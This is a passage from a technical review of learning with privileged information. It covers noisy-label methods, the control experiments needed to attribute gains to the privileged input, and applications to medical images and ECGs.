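| ImageNet-PI, more noise | 47.2% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 62.1% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, most of the gain disappears without the real annotation data, which is good evidence that the content of x* matters there. On CIFAR-10N, the random vectors alone give most of the gain, and a method without x* performs even better.

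Pi-DUAL can also find wrong labels, because f tends to give them a low probability. On CIFAR-10H, this separated wrong from correct labels with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.810 for the baseline, and the gate alone reached 0.982. On CIFAR-100N, where x* is coarser, the gate reached only 0.726. A hospital could use this method to send the most suspicious labels back to a radiologist.

Pi-DUAL assumes that labelling mistakes depend on x* and not on the image. This assumption fails when annotators are in a hurry, because they are more likely to miss a faint shadow than a large one. Pi-DUAL can also treat an unusual but correct label as an error. It flagged a photograph correctly labelled "crane" and predicted "fire truck" instead. In medicine, labels for rare diseases would probably be most at risk.

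### Later variants

*Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) obtains the average over x* from an ordinary network by randomly replacing x* with a placeholder value during training. The network learns to predict both with and without x*, and it receives the placeholder when in use. On CIFAR-10H, this reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for the baseline. Pi-DUAL's accuracy was much higher, but Knockout is simpler and applies to any missing input.

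*Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) gives each annotator a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each recorded label given each true label. Unlike a coin-toss model, such a table can represent an annotator who misses 30% of pneumonias but rarely reports one that is not there. *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) uses annotator data after training to calibrate a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of one. Calibrating on noisy labels without such data tended to give sets that were larger than necessary. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (2026) extends the probabilistic approach to models that reason before they compare inputs such as images and text. It jointly trains two distributions over the reasoning, one that uses privileged information and one that depends only on the input.

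Sometimes the records contain the correct labels, so no noise model is needed. In ODIR-5K, a collection of photographs of both eyes, the disease labels describe the patient, so a healthy eye can be labeled with a disease that only the other eye has. The dataset also includes doctors' keywords for each eye, and *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* takes each eye's labels directly from them.

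## Testing whether the gain comes from the privileged information

Adding x* to training usually changes other things too. The network gains an extra head or a second component, the loss gains a term, and the developers get more settings to tune. Any of these can improve a model on its own, so beating the baseline does not show that the content of x* helped. Testing this requires controls that change x* and keep everything else the same.

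### Replacing the privileged input

The most direct control is to rerun the method with the same x* for every training example, such as all zeros. The architecture, loss and schedule are unchanged, so any remaining gain cannot come from x*.

The effect of a constant input depends on the method. In generalized distillation, a teacher that receives only a constant can learn only how common the outcome is. Suppose 5% of all patients have the disease and λ = 0.5. For a group with a true risk of 30%, the student learns to predict 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. This is a version of label smoothing, a common way to reduce overfitting that needs no privileged information. It worsens calibration but can improve AUROC. If the teacher also receives x, a constant x* turns the method into self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same input. In Yang and colleagues' web-ranking experiments,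 this control produced almost no gain.

For SVM+, a constant is a poor control, because examples with identical x* must share one slack, which makes the method much stricter than an ordinary SVM. Random features are a fairer control. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014), in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, found that SVM+ did as well with random features as with the real privileged ones. A likely reason is that random features still let the correcting function give different examples different slacks. SVM+ also has more settings to tune than an ordinary SVM, so there are more classifiers to choose from. Lapin and colleagues proved that x* reduces to one weight per example, so some random weightings will happen to suit the validation data. Yang and colleagues cite Serra-Toro and colleagues for the broader finding that the benefit of x* depends critically on choices such as preprocessing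 and the split between training and validation data.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that neural networks can also gain from random vectors, which let them memorize wrong labels without using the image. A model trained with the real x* therefore has to outperform one trained with random vectors, as well as the baseline.

A third option is to shuffle x* across patients, which preserves the distribution of its values but breaks their connection to x and y. Shuffling only among patients with the same label preserves the connection to y, so if a gain remains, x* is probably acting as a second copy of the label.

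Researchers can also degrade x* gradually, as Bokov and colleagues did in their circle experiment. If the gain fades to zero as x* becomes noisier, it is hard to explain by architecture. A gain that comes from the privileged information need not grow steadily with the quality of x*, because a very predictive x* can make the student worse, but it should disappear when x* is pure noise.

### A fair baseline

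Distillation adds the settings λ and T. Trying five values of each gives 25 versions of the method. If all 25 are equally good and their validation scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will look about 0.04 better than the average. Researchers can avoid reporting this illusory gain by scoring the chosen version on test data they didn't use to choose it. The baseline should also get 25 trials, for example of its learning rate and regularization strength.

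Equal training time is harder to define, because a fixed number of epochs may be too few for one model and too many for another. On two of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the baseline overfitted in the later epochs, so training it longer would have made it worse. Training should therefore stop for each model when its validation score stops improving.

Plotting the gain against training-set size helps show whether it comes from the privileged information. If the labels are correct and the model is flexible enough, a gain from privileged information should shrink as the data grow. A gain of the same size at 500 and 50,000 cases then suggests a better architecture, a poorly tuned baseline or label leakage. If the labels are noisy or the model is too simple, however, a lasting gain can still come from the privileged information.

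Chance is a particular problem in medicine because test sets are often small. With 200 test patients, 30 of whom have the outcome, the measured AUROC of a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05. Testing both models on the same patients removes some of this noise from the comparison. But even if their measured AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9 across such test sets, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, as large as many reported gains. Training with five random seeds on the same split does not reduce this error, because the test patients stay the same. Researchers also need several splits or a larger test set.

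### Rerunning the standard experiments

Provodin and colleagues applied several of these controls to generalized distillation and to TRAM, the two-headed network that discards its privileged head. They first tested the artificial problem in which x* is the exact distance to the true boundary. With 200 training cases, the student's accuracy was 0.95 and the baseline's was 0.87. By 2,000 cases, the student was no longer more accurate than the baseline.

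This result alone is not evidence against x*, because a gain in sample efficiency should shrink as the training set grows. The labels are noisy, so even the true boundary agrees with only about 95.5% of them. The student had almost reached this limit with 200 cases, so it had little room to improve with more data, while the baseline could catch up. The experiment does show that the gain is limited to small training sets, even when x* nearly reveals the answer. A developer with 2,000 labelled cases would have gained nothing from x*.

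In the digit experiment, the gain from a teacher with full-size images disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained the models for longer. The original baseline had probably not finished learning, so distillation had sped up training without improving the final result. Faster training has some value, as it did for the tabular foundation model that needed fewer epochs, but very little for a small network trained on a few hundred images.

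The next rerun used measurements from a robot arm. The task is to predict the turning force at one joint from the arm's position, velocity and acceleration, and x* is the force at the other joints. Provodin and colleagues included an all-zeros teacher as a control. The algebra shows why such a teacher can help. A student that minimizes

(1 − λ)(y − f(x))² + λ(0 − f(x))²

learns to predict (1 − λ) times the average of y given x, so the teacher only shrinks the predictions. Suppose that the correct prediction for a case is 1, and that the baseline's estimates vary around it with variance 0.5 from one training set to another. The baseline's expected squared error is 0.5. With λ = 0.25, the error becomes 0.25² + 0.75² × 0.5 ≈ 0.34. The student has improved by a third, and its teacher knew nothing.

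In a rerun of an artificial problem from the original TRAM paper by Collier and colleagues, TRAM performed as well with zeros in place of x* as with the real x*. The two-headed design was therefore enough to produce the whole result in this problem.

Provodin and colleagues then compared both methods with the baseline on four real datasets. The teachers did much better than the baseline, but neither method's student did. On the heart disease data, the normalized AUROCs were as follows:

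| Model | Receives x* in use | Normalized AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | 67.4 |
| Baseline | No | 61.6 |
| TRAM | No | 61.6 |
| Distillation | No | 61.1 |

If the scores are normalized in the usual way, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking, they correspond to ordinary AUROCs of about 0.84 for the teacher and 0.81 for the other three. On the normalized scale, TRAM recovered none of the teacher's 5.8-point lead, and distillation finished half a point below the baseline.

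### How far the result reaches

These experiments are good evidence that generalized distillation and TRAM do not help by default. They are weaker evidence about other uses of privileged information, for four reasons.

The networks were small, so they had less capacity to memorize wrong labels, which x* helps to prevent. With larger networks and noisy labels, Pi-DUAL lost most of its gain on CIFAR-10H when random vectors replaced the annotation data, so it passed a version of the control that TRAM failed.

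The data were mostly tabular, so the results provide little evidence about image models. A radiologist's outline shows a network which few hundred pixels of a scan matter, but finding the relevant inputs in a table of 20 columns is much easier.

The samples were moderate to large, which leaves the baseline little room for improvement. That room probably depends on the number of positive cases rather than the number of rows. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of privileged distillation over self-distillation grew as positive labels became rarer. Results on their three public datasets are consistent with this. The gain over the baseline was 9.5% on Yahoo, which had about 356 training searches with at least one positive result, 4.5% on Web30k, which had about 640, and 3.7% on Istella, which had about 2,050. Three datasets that also differ in other ways cannot establish a trend. But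 a hospital with 20,000 surgical patients, of whom 1% die, has only 200 deaths to learn from, and may be in the range where x* still helps.

Lastly, Provodin and colleagues chose which columns to treat as privileged. A column that happens to predict the label differs from an explanation an expert wrote to help a learner. This choice also affects studies with positive results, since Yang and colleagues and Martínez-García and colleagues both picked the features most correlated with the label.

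### Later versions and newer studies

The paper first appeared in August 2024, and Provodin and colleagues presented it that year at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. The 2025 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* explicitly narrows the analysis of learning using privileged information (LUPI) to "two main LUPI methods", generalized distillation and marginalization with shared weights. Provodin and colleagues still draw a broad conclusion, arguing that theory gives little justification for when the approach should work and that current methods fail to transfer knowledge effectively.

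No direct reply or independent rerun seems to have appeared by December 2026. New studies continue to report gains, and some leave open the question that Provodin and colleagues raised. In the method of Martínez-García and colleagues, the deployed student has two networks. By their formulas, it performs twice as many hidden-layer operations as the baseline, so a baseline of equal size might close part of the gap. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* transfers x* through a one-layer component to limit the number of extra parameters. This reduces but does not remove the difference in architecture, and a run with a constant x* would show what the component contributes by itself.

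Researchers who train language models with teachers that see privileged text have begun to run similar controls. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) compared a strong teacher given only the problem with the same teacher given a worked solution as well. Adding the solutions lowered the student's average score from 53.6% to 51.2% and made it worse on six of seven benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that privileged text mainly controls how much the student reasons before it answers, and that solutions suppress this reasoning. Distillation with the solution might still have looked like a success if it had been compared only with a baseline that had no teacher.

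*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) illustrates a problem with testing a method on cases the baseline got wrong. Its "unsolved" questions are those the original models failed in all 12 attempts, but the same untrained models solved 7% to 24% of them when given eight attempts per question. Some of the original failures were bad luck or grading errors. To rule this out, the study built a stricter set that required 16 failed attempts confirmed by two judges, which left only 60, 24 and 11 questions for its three model sizes. The same can happen with patients. If researchers pick the 100 patients that one baseline misclassified, a second baseline with a different seed will classify some of them correctly, and so will any new method.

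### Why a strong teacher proves little

Papers often present the teacher's high score as evidence that x* is valuable. It is evidence that x* would be valuable at the bedside. The teacher's lead over the baseline in expected squared error has three parts:

lead = E[Var(q(x, x*) | x)] + (baseline's distance from η) − (teacher's distance from q).

No student can recover the first part, the variation in risk that x cannot predict. With accurate labels, the student can gain at most the second part.

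The heart disease scores fit this account, although AUROC can't be split into parts as cleanly. If the baseline was already close to η, the whole lead came from information missing from the ordinary columns. Before trying any method, developers can check for this by training the baseline on a quarter, half and all of their data. If its score has stopped rising, x* can't help much unless the labels are noisy or the model is too simple.

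*PAST* (2026) proves that a teacher that always succeeds can still transfer nothing to its student. In its example, the task is to write T bits that are all equal. The student chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or about 0.2% for ten bits. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's own attempt in advance and writes that bit in every position, so it always succeeds.

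The student now learns to match the teacher at each position, given only the bits so far. The last bit is an independent coin toss, so the earlier bits contain no information about it. To the student, the teacher appears to write 0 and 1 half the time each, which the student already does. Distillation therefore leaves the student unchanged, with a success rate of 0.2% against the teacher's 100%. The student could easily solve this task by repeating its first bit, but it cannot learn that rule from the teacher's behaviour.

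A weaker teacher can also produce a better student. *VC-OPD* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and gave the teacher one of four kinds of x*: the full reasoning, the correct answer, a general caption, or a cue about what in the image matters for the question. The teacher's score did not determine the student's, and the best students came from teachers with lower scores. *VC-OPD* concludes that a good x* is relevant to the task but can also be recovered from the ordinary input. For a chest X-ray, this suggests using an outline of the suspicious area rather than the final diagnosis, because the diagnosis would give the teacher a near-perfect score but add little to what the student learns from the label.

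### Questions to ask of any paper

- Did the researchers rerun the method with a constant, random or shuffled x*, and did the gain disappear?
- Does the baseline have the same number of parameters, and did they also try distillation from a teacher that receives only x?
- Did the baseline get as many tuning trials, and did each model train until its own validation score stopped improving?
- Did they choose every setting and stopping point without looking at the test data?
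- Do they report results for several training-set sizes, and was the baseline still improving at the largest?
- Do they give the difference between the two models over several seeds and several splits, with its spread?
- Do they report the teacher's score separately, and base their claim on the student's?

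## Medical images trained with masks, reports and second scans

For medical images, the usual privileged inputs are written reports, other scans of the same person, and outlines that experts drew for research. The reports and outlines are mostly interpretations of the image itself, while another scan may show things that the image cannot.

### Outlines and other marks on the image

Masks that outline skin lesions can help a network detect melanoma when they are used only in training. In *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018), a network that received whole photographs reached an AUROC of 0.802. Using the mask to remove the background lowered this to 0.726, and supplying the mask as a fourth colour channel lowered it to 0.729. When the mask was used only in training, to make the network concentrate on the mole, the AUROC was 0.815. Removing the background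 probably hurts because the skin around a lesion helps with the diagnosis.

Rahi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification*, extended the training-only approach using HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. Their teacher receives each photograph whole and again with everything outside the mask blacked out. The student receives only the whole photograph and learns the teacher's soft labels, a map of the image regions the teacher relies on, and which lesions the teacher treats as similar. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the seven kinds, so rare kinds count as much as common ones.

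| Training of the student | HAM10000, held-out lesions | Second collection (ISIC 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels only (baseline) | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| Soft labels from an ordinary teacher | 0.714 | 0.671 |
| Soft labels from a teacher with masks | 0.727 | 0.663 |
| Extra loss for locating the lesion | 0.691 | 0.619 |
| Full method | 0.773 | 0.732 |

On the second collection, only the full method beat the baseline. All eleven alternatives that Rahi and colleagues tested, most of which used masks, did worse. A plain image classifier of the same type as the teacher, trained without masks, scored 0.754 on the first collection and 0.730 on the second, so the small student may have gained mainly by imitating a larger network. Running the full method with a teacher that never sees a mask would settle this. The second collection is also a mild test, because HAM10000 supplied the training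 images for the same competition.

*Learning Using Privileged Information for Segmenting Tumors on Digital Mammograms* (Tzortzis, Makantasis and colleagues, 2024) uses enhanced images as the privileged input. The models outline tumours on patches of mammograms, and the teacher receives each patch together with two contrast-adjusted copies. Software computes these copies from the patch itself, so the deployed model could use them too, and they are an ordinary input that the student isn't given. The gain is still fairly consistent. Across 16 combinations of training data, a student with λ = 0.4 beat the baseline in 15, with an average F1 score of 0.62 against 0.57. The teacher averaged 0.63. However, all 16 combinations share the same 20 test patients. The baseline also varied from run to run, and distillation from a teacher trained on unenhanced patches might have stabilised it just as well.

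A third study used expert masks to help a model work on unfamiliar machines. Korevaar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Learning from Privileged Medical Imaging Information*, trained a network to detect three kinds of fluid in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Their 68 scans, of about 100 slices each, came from three manufacturers' machines. They trained on two machines and tested on the third, using each as the test machine in turn. From the fluid masks they computed a severity score between 0 and 5, which the network learned to predict along with the label. Accuracy on the unfamiliar machine rose from 0.911 ± 0.01 to 0.934 ± 0.01. Seven established methods for handling new data sources scored between 0.880 and 0.911, so none beat the baseline.

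Strictly speaking, the severity score is an extra prediction target, and it contains the label. The score is 25 times the share of fluid pixels in the slice, rounded up, so it is zero exactly when there is no fluid. Beyond the label, it adds only the amount of fluid, which a network cannot predict without finding the fluid. The raw number of fluid pixels describes the amount in more detail, but predicting that number gave an accuracy of only 0.902 ± 0.02. Korevaar and colleagues think the large range of values made the number hard to predict. The format of the privileged information therefore mattered at least as much as its content. A control that shuffled the scores among slices with fluid would show whether the amount matters.

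### Reports and records

Radiology reports take little extra work to collect as privileged input, since radiologists write them anyway. In *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?*, Bergström, Yue and Johansson (2025) distilled from a teacher that received both the image and the report. They compared this with self-distillation, using several pretrained image networks.

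In one of their tasks, the label was one of five findings that software had extracted from the reports. With 5% of the training data, a text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, while the best image classifier had 0.80. Although the teacher was far more accurate than the image models, its students did no better than self-distilled ones. The ECG calculation predicts this, because when x* determines y, the soft labels are almost identical to the hard ones.

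Another task was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 12 months. The text alone gave an AUROC of 0.57, the same as the best image model. Distillation from this weak teacher still consistently improved students trained on few cases, while self-distillation did not. This fits the rule that soft labels help most when the outcome remains uncertain even given x*. Only four of the six image networks improved, however. The images were also simulated X-rays, which Bergström and colleagues computed from CT scans.

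They found a similar split for pretraining. Networks that had learned to match images to reports did well on findings that reports mention, at least with few labelled cases, but much worse at estimating a patient's age, which radiologists rarely discuss. Networks that learned from images alone, or from images and text without forcing the two to match, kept the information about age.

Training with reports might also help a network focus on the relevant parts of an image. In *On the effectiveness of multimodal privileged knowledge distillation*, Baur, Benova and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network on chest X-rays, using soft labels that a language model had produced from the reports. The language model's AUROC was 0.99, while the image network's was 0.77, the same as the baseline's. However, the image network's attention map, which shows the parts of the image that it weights most,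 overlapped more with boxes drawn by experts. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, rose from 0.04 ± 0.03 to 0.15 ± 0.04 over five random seeds.

The benefit did not extend to mammograms, where the teacher was a classifier that used tabular records. The teacher's AUROC was 0.86 for masses and 0.90 for calcium deposits. The student's overlap with the experts' regions fell from 0.06 to 0.03 for masses and from 0.07 to 0.04 for calcium deposits, but neither change was statistically significant. The student's AUROC was 0.64 for masses, compared with 0.62 for the baseline, and did not improve for calcium deposits.

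Even the gain on X-rays is hard to attribute to what the radiologists wrote. The student received only the teacher's probabilities, which contain no information about where a finding is. Softer targets alone may have made the attention map less erratic, and self-distillation would test that. *APED-CXR* (2026) uses the text more directly. The student proposes regions on the X-ray, and a teacher given both the image and the report scores how well each region supports a given finding. These scores become training targets for the student's map. If the report mentions fluid beside the left lung, the teacher can give a region on the right a low score, whereas a soft label for "fluid" doesn't indicate the side.

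### Genes and second scans

Researchers have used privileged inputs that add facts about the patient since at least 2014, when Duan and colleagues trained a model with genetic data to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. Tang (2026) cites this example in *Two for One*. Genetic risk that does not show in the retina is like the independent features in the linear model, which can help only by making training more precise.

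A second scan is usually easier to predict from the first. An MRI examination consists of several sequences, and Warner and colleagues count each as a separate modality because each measures a different property of the tissue. Chen and colleagues developed a method for outlining brain tumours in which the teacher reads several sequences and the student reads one. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* that the method's loss gives less weight to the teacher's wrong predictions. The student's gain should differ between parts of the tumour. One common sequence shows swelling clearly, while another shows where the tumour takes up an injected contrast agent. A student given only the first can learn where swelling ends, but its input lacks much of the information about contrast uptake.

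Ma and colleagues checked more carefully than most whether their gains could be due to chance. They collected data from 510 patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan, 113 of whom had COVID-19, and trained an X-ray classifier with a teacher model that used the CT scans. The teacher's prediction served as an extra label only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sick patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared, which is 0.5 for guessing. Fifteen of the 16 versions of the method beat the baseline, and the average gain across all 16 was 0.020, but no single version's gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

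They then preregistered a stricter experiment. They gave the baseline 16 restarts for every split and seed, matching the new method, and used validation data to choose the best run for each. The new method led by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.068 across patients. The baseline's balanced accuracy was only about 0.62, so neither model is good. Ordinary distillation from the CT teacher did not help. The teacher's confident predictions mostly agreed with the true labels, so the extra loss mainly gave more weight to patients whose CT scans were clear. SVM+ also uses privileged input to weight examples, but it emphasizes hard cases instead of clear ones.

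A second scan can also be of the same type as the first, such as an earlier mammogram. *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation* (Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to predict breast cancer risk from the current examination alone. The student first predicts a compact representation of each earlier examination, much as knowledge transfer predicts frames. It then passes these predictions, with the current examination, to a network designed for real histories. It also learns from the soft labels of teachers that receive the real history, each predicting risk for a different number of years ahead. The table gives AUROCs for cancer within five years, averaged over ten splits by patient.

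| Cohort | Patients with a later cancer | Model of current examination only | Student | Model with real history in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAW-CC | 533 | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| OMI-DB | 2,583 | 0.760 | 0.793 | 0.797 |
| EMBED | 402 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.784 |

The student predicted cancer within one year better than the single-examination model in OMI-DB but slightly worse in the other two cohorts. On CSAW-CC, Karimian and colleagues found that filling the empty places in the history with copies of the current examination, or with average representations of past ones, did not reproduce the gain, so the learned predictions matter. Still, a student without the history matched models that had it, which it could not have done if earlier images contained much that the current one lacks. The history may have helped mainly by making training easier, or the gain may come partly from distillation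 itself. Testing teachers given only the current examination would distinguish these explanations.

### Two eyes in training, one in use

Clinics usually photograph both retinas, but one photograph may be too blurred or dark to use. Tang cites population studies in which about 92–94% of participants had usable photographs of both eyes. *Two for One* examines whether a model trained on both eyes can then work with either one alone.

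The teacher computes 384 features from each eye, averages the two sets and classifies the average with a linear layer. The student is the same network as the baseline and trains on the same batches, in which each eye is a separate example. The training loss is

L = BCE(ŷ_teacher, y) + BCE(ŷ_student, y) + α · average of ‖Z_student − Z_teacher‖²,

where BCE is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label, Z is a network's 384 features and α = 0.1. The last term updates only the student and pulls its features towards the two-eye average. The student can match this average only as far as one eye predicts the other. Since the student and the baseline have the same architecture, extra parameters cannot explain a difference between them.

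Tang used ODIR-5K, split by patient. The test set has about 590 patients, including 28 with age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina) and 189 with diabetic retinopathy. Each table cell gives the baseline's score, then the student's. Recall is the share of true cases that the model detects.

| Disease and eye | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration, left | 0.931 → 0.966 | 0.696 → 0.651 | 0.760 → 0.595 | 0.679 → 0.786 |
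| Macular degeneration, right | 0.801 → 0.810 | 0.446 → 0.413 | 0.769 → 0.579 | 0.357 → 0.393 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, left | 0.789 → 0.836 | 0.511 → 0.772 | 0.078 → 0.760 | 0.917 → 0.587 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, right | 0.825 → 0.837 | 0.759 → 0.778 | 0.741 → 0.803 | 0.577 → 0.582 |

In the first row, the baseline found 19 of the 28 cases and raised 6 false alarms, while the student found 22 and raised 15. Part of this difference comes from the alarm threshold, which Tang set separately for each model, but AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold, also fell. AUROC can still rise because it counts every pair of a sick and a healthy patient equally, so moving a few sick patients up from the middle of the ranking improves many pairs. AUPRC depends more on the top of the ranking, where a few healthy patients with high scores lower it a lot. The 95% intervals for the two AUROCs, 0.846–0.984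 and 0.936–0.987, overlap heavily.

The left-eye result for diabetic retinopathy has a different problem. With 32.2% of test patients positive, a recall of 0.917 and a false-positive rate of 0.766, the baseline's precision should be

0.322 × 0.917 / (0.322 × 0.917 + 0.678 × 0.766) ≈ 0.36,

but the published value is 0.078. That value would be correct if about 7% of the patients had the disease. The published interval for the false-positive rate, 0.744–0.787, is also only about half as wide as one would expect with some 400 healthy patients. The baseline's scores in this row may therefore come from a different test set, in which case the large gains for left eyes with diabetic retinopathy are not a valid comparison.

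The labels also add some doubt, because in ODIR-5K they describe the patient rather than each eye. Tang apparently used them unchanged, since the recall values for macular degeneration are multiples of 1/28 for both left and right eyes. Some of the right eyes that the models missed may therefore have been healthy.

The last row is the most trustworthy, with 189 cases and no visible error. Its gain in AUROC is 0.012, with almost identical intervals. Tang also froze both networks and trained a new linear classifier on their features. The student's features were better by about 2 points of AUROC for macular degeneration and 3 for diabetic retinopathy. All these comparisons share one split, and Tang acknowledges this and the small test set as limitations. The results are weak evidence of a small improvement in ranking. They do not show that the second eye caused it, which could be tested with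 a teacher that receives the same eye twice.

### Images from another hospital

The limit η(x) applies only when training cases and new cases come from the same distribution. The relationship between x and y can change at another hospital, and a model may then fail there no matter how many cases from the first hospital it was trained on. Neural networks often rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. If most patients with an enlarged heart come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognize that hospital's images instead of enlarged hearts. Training with a mask could help by making the network ignore the part of the image that contains the shortcut. This benefit need not shrink as the training set grows.

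In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this idea by building shortcuts into chest X-ray data. For enlarged hearts, they mixed images from two sources so that the source predicted the disease correctly 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray beam, which passes from front to back in some images and from back to front in others. They also built versions without a shortcut. The pneumonia masks were boxes drawn by experts, while the mask for enlarged hearts was a circle that hid the edges of the image.

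One method scrambles the pixels outside the mask during training. Another shows the network both the intact and the scrambled image and penalizes differences between their features. A third penalizes the network when pixels outside the mask influence its answer. The table gives average AUROCs over ten random seeds.

| Training method | Heart, shortcut | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
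|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Matching features | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Penalty on outside pixels | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The baseline scored 0.20, worse than guessing, because the link between the shortcut and the diagnosis was reversed in the test data. Masks helped when there was a shortcut to suppress, but otherwise they made little difference or did harm, and scrambling the surroundings reduced pneumonia detection to guessing. These shortcuts are much stronger than most that occur naturally, so the gains in practice would probably be smaller.

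Networks that focused better on the relevant pixels did not reliably transfer better. In the pneumonia task with a shortcut, matching features raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the network's saliency map (another way of showing which pixels matter) and the experts' boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Penalizing outside pixels gave the best overlap, but the network then detected pneumonia no better than chance. So the improved attention maps of Baur and colleagues are not evidence that their model would work better elsewhere. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can still apply filters it learned inside the mask to the rest of a new image. A mask also cannot remove a shortcut that lies within it, such as a machine's characteristic noise.

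This account fits the retinal scans, where predicting fluid severity made noise patterns less useful to the network. It also explains why most uses of masks failed to help with skin lesions, where the surrounding skin contains real diagnostic evidence. Second scans don't generally protect models either. On chest X-rays from an outside source, every model Ma and colleagues tested performed at chance, with or without a CT teacher.

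Before paying for masks, developers can check for a shortcut by training a model on only the part of the image outside the region of interest. If the model predicts the disease well and doctors see no medical reason for that, the images contain a shortcut that masks could remove. Testing whether removing it helps requires images from a hospital that contributed nothing to training.

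## Physiological signals and patient records over time

Physiological signals suit training with privileged information because the ordinary input is often easier and cheaper to collect than the more informative one. A clinic can record an ECG in minutes, and many watches record a simple version. An echocardiogram requires a scanner and a skilled operator, and most people have one only after a doctor suspects a problem. Hospitals also keep both recordings for many past patients, so paired training data already exist.

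In many of these data sets, however, the costly test also supplies the label. For example, an echo report records whether the heart pumps weakly, which is the diagnosis the ECG model is trained to predict. Using the report as privileged input then adds only the information it contains beyond that diagnosis.

### Electrocardiograms trained with richer data

A hospital ECG has 12 leads, each a different view of the heart's electrical activity, while most smartwatches record one. Oikonomou, Aminorroaya and Khera (2026), in *Wearable-Echo-FM*, paired 194,551 one-lead ECGs with echocardiogram reports from 77,378 adults. They first trained an ECG network and a text network to place each ECG close to its own report, as CLIP does with images and captions. They then fine-tuned the ECG network on between 250 and 250,260 separate labelled ECGs. The baseline was a network with random initial weights.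 The table gives AUROCs on held-out patients.

| Condition | Baseline, all labelled ECGs | Pretrained, all labelled ECGs | Baseline, about 0.5% | Pretrained, about 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.548 | 0.855 |
| Poor filling between beats | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Any of several structural diseases | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.496 | 0.863 |

With all the labels, pretraining raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.018. The gain was large only with about 0.5% of the labels, or 617 to 1,251 ECGs depending on the condition (Brown, 2026, *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG*). An input that reduces the need for labelled data should produce this pattern, but so would any useful pretraining. A network pretrained on the same 194,551 ECGs without the reports, for example by filling in hidden stretches of the signal, would also have started with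 better features than a randomly initialised one. The baseline trained on the small set of labels was also very weak. Its AUROC of 0.496 was no better than chance, and a simpler model based on a few standard ECG measurements might have done better.

The scarcity of labels is also partly artificial, because a hospital with 194,551 echo reports can use software to extract the diagnoses and train on them directly. The low-label results are more relevant to rare diseases, for which even a large hospital may have only a few hundred cases. Brown reports that adapting the model to such diseases is the next step. The ECGs were also single leads taken from hospital recordings, so performance on real watch recordings is unknown.

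*EchoingECG* (Gao, Kim and McIntosh, 2025) compares the same pretraining with and without echocardiograms. The ECG network learns to match clinical notes, and a second loss, with a weight of 10%, pulls its features towards those that a frozen network computes from echo videos. The training set had 88,291 ECGs with notes but only 814 with echo videos. The paper also tries representing each recording as a single point or as a mean and a variance for each feature. The variance lets the network treat a noisy ECG as compatible with many reports.

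The test was to detect an ejection fraction below 40%, which means that the main pumping chamber pushes out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. The model had no labelled examples and only compared each ECG with written descriptions. Balanced accuracy was as follows:

| Representation of each recording | Notes only | Notes and echo videos |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | 56.8% | 61.2% |
| Mean and variance | 62.0% | 63.2% |

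Adding the variance helped more than adding the echo videos, which improved the better version by only 1.2 points. On a second data set with 125 test recordings, the videos raised balanced accuracy from 61.7% to 62.4%, a difference of one or two recordings. Training included so few echo videos that these results are weak evidence of what a larger collection could add. The variance also helped identify which predictions were more reliable. When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's features with all the available labels, it was right 84.4% of the time for ECGs with below-average uncertainty and 73.4% for the rest.

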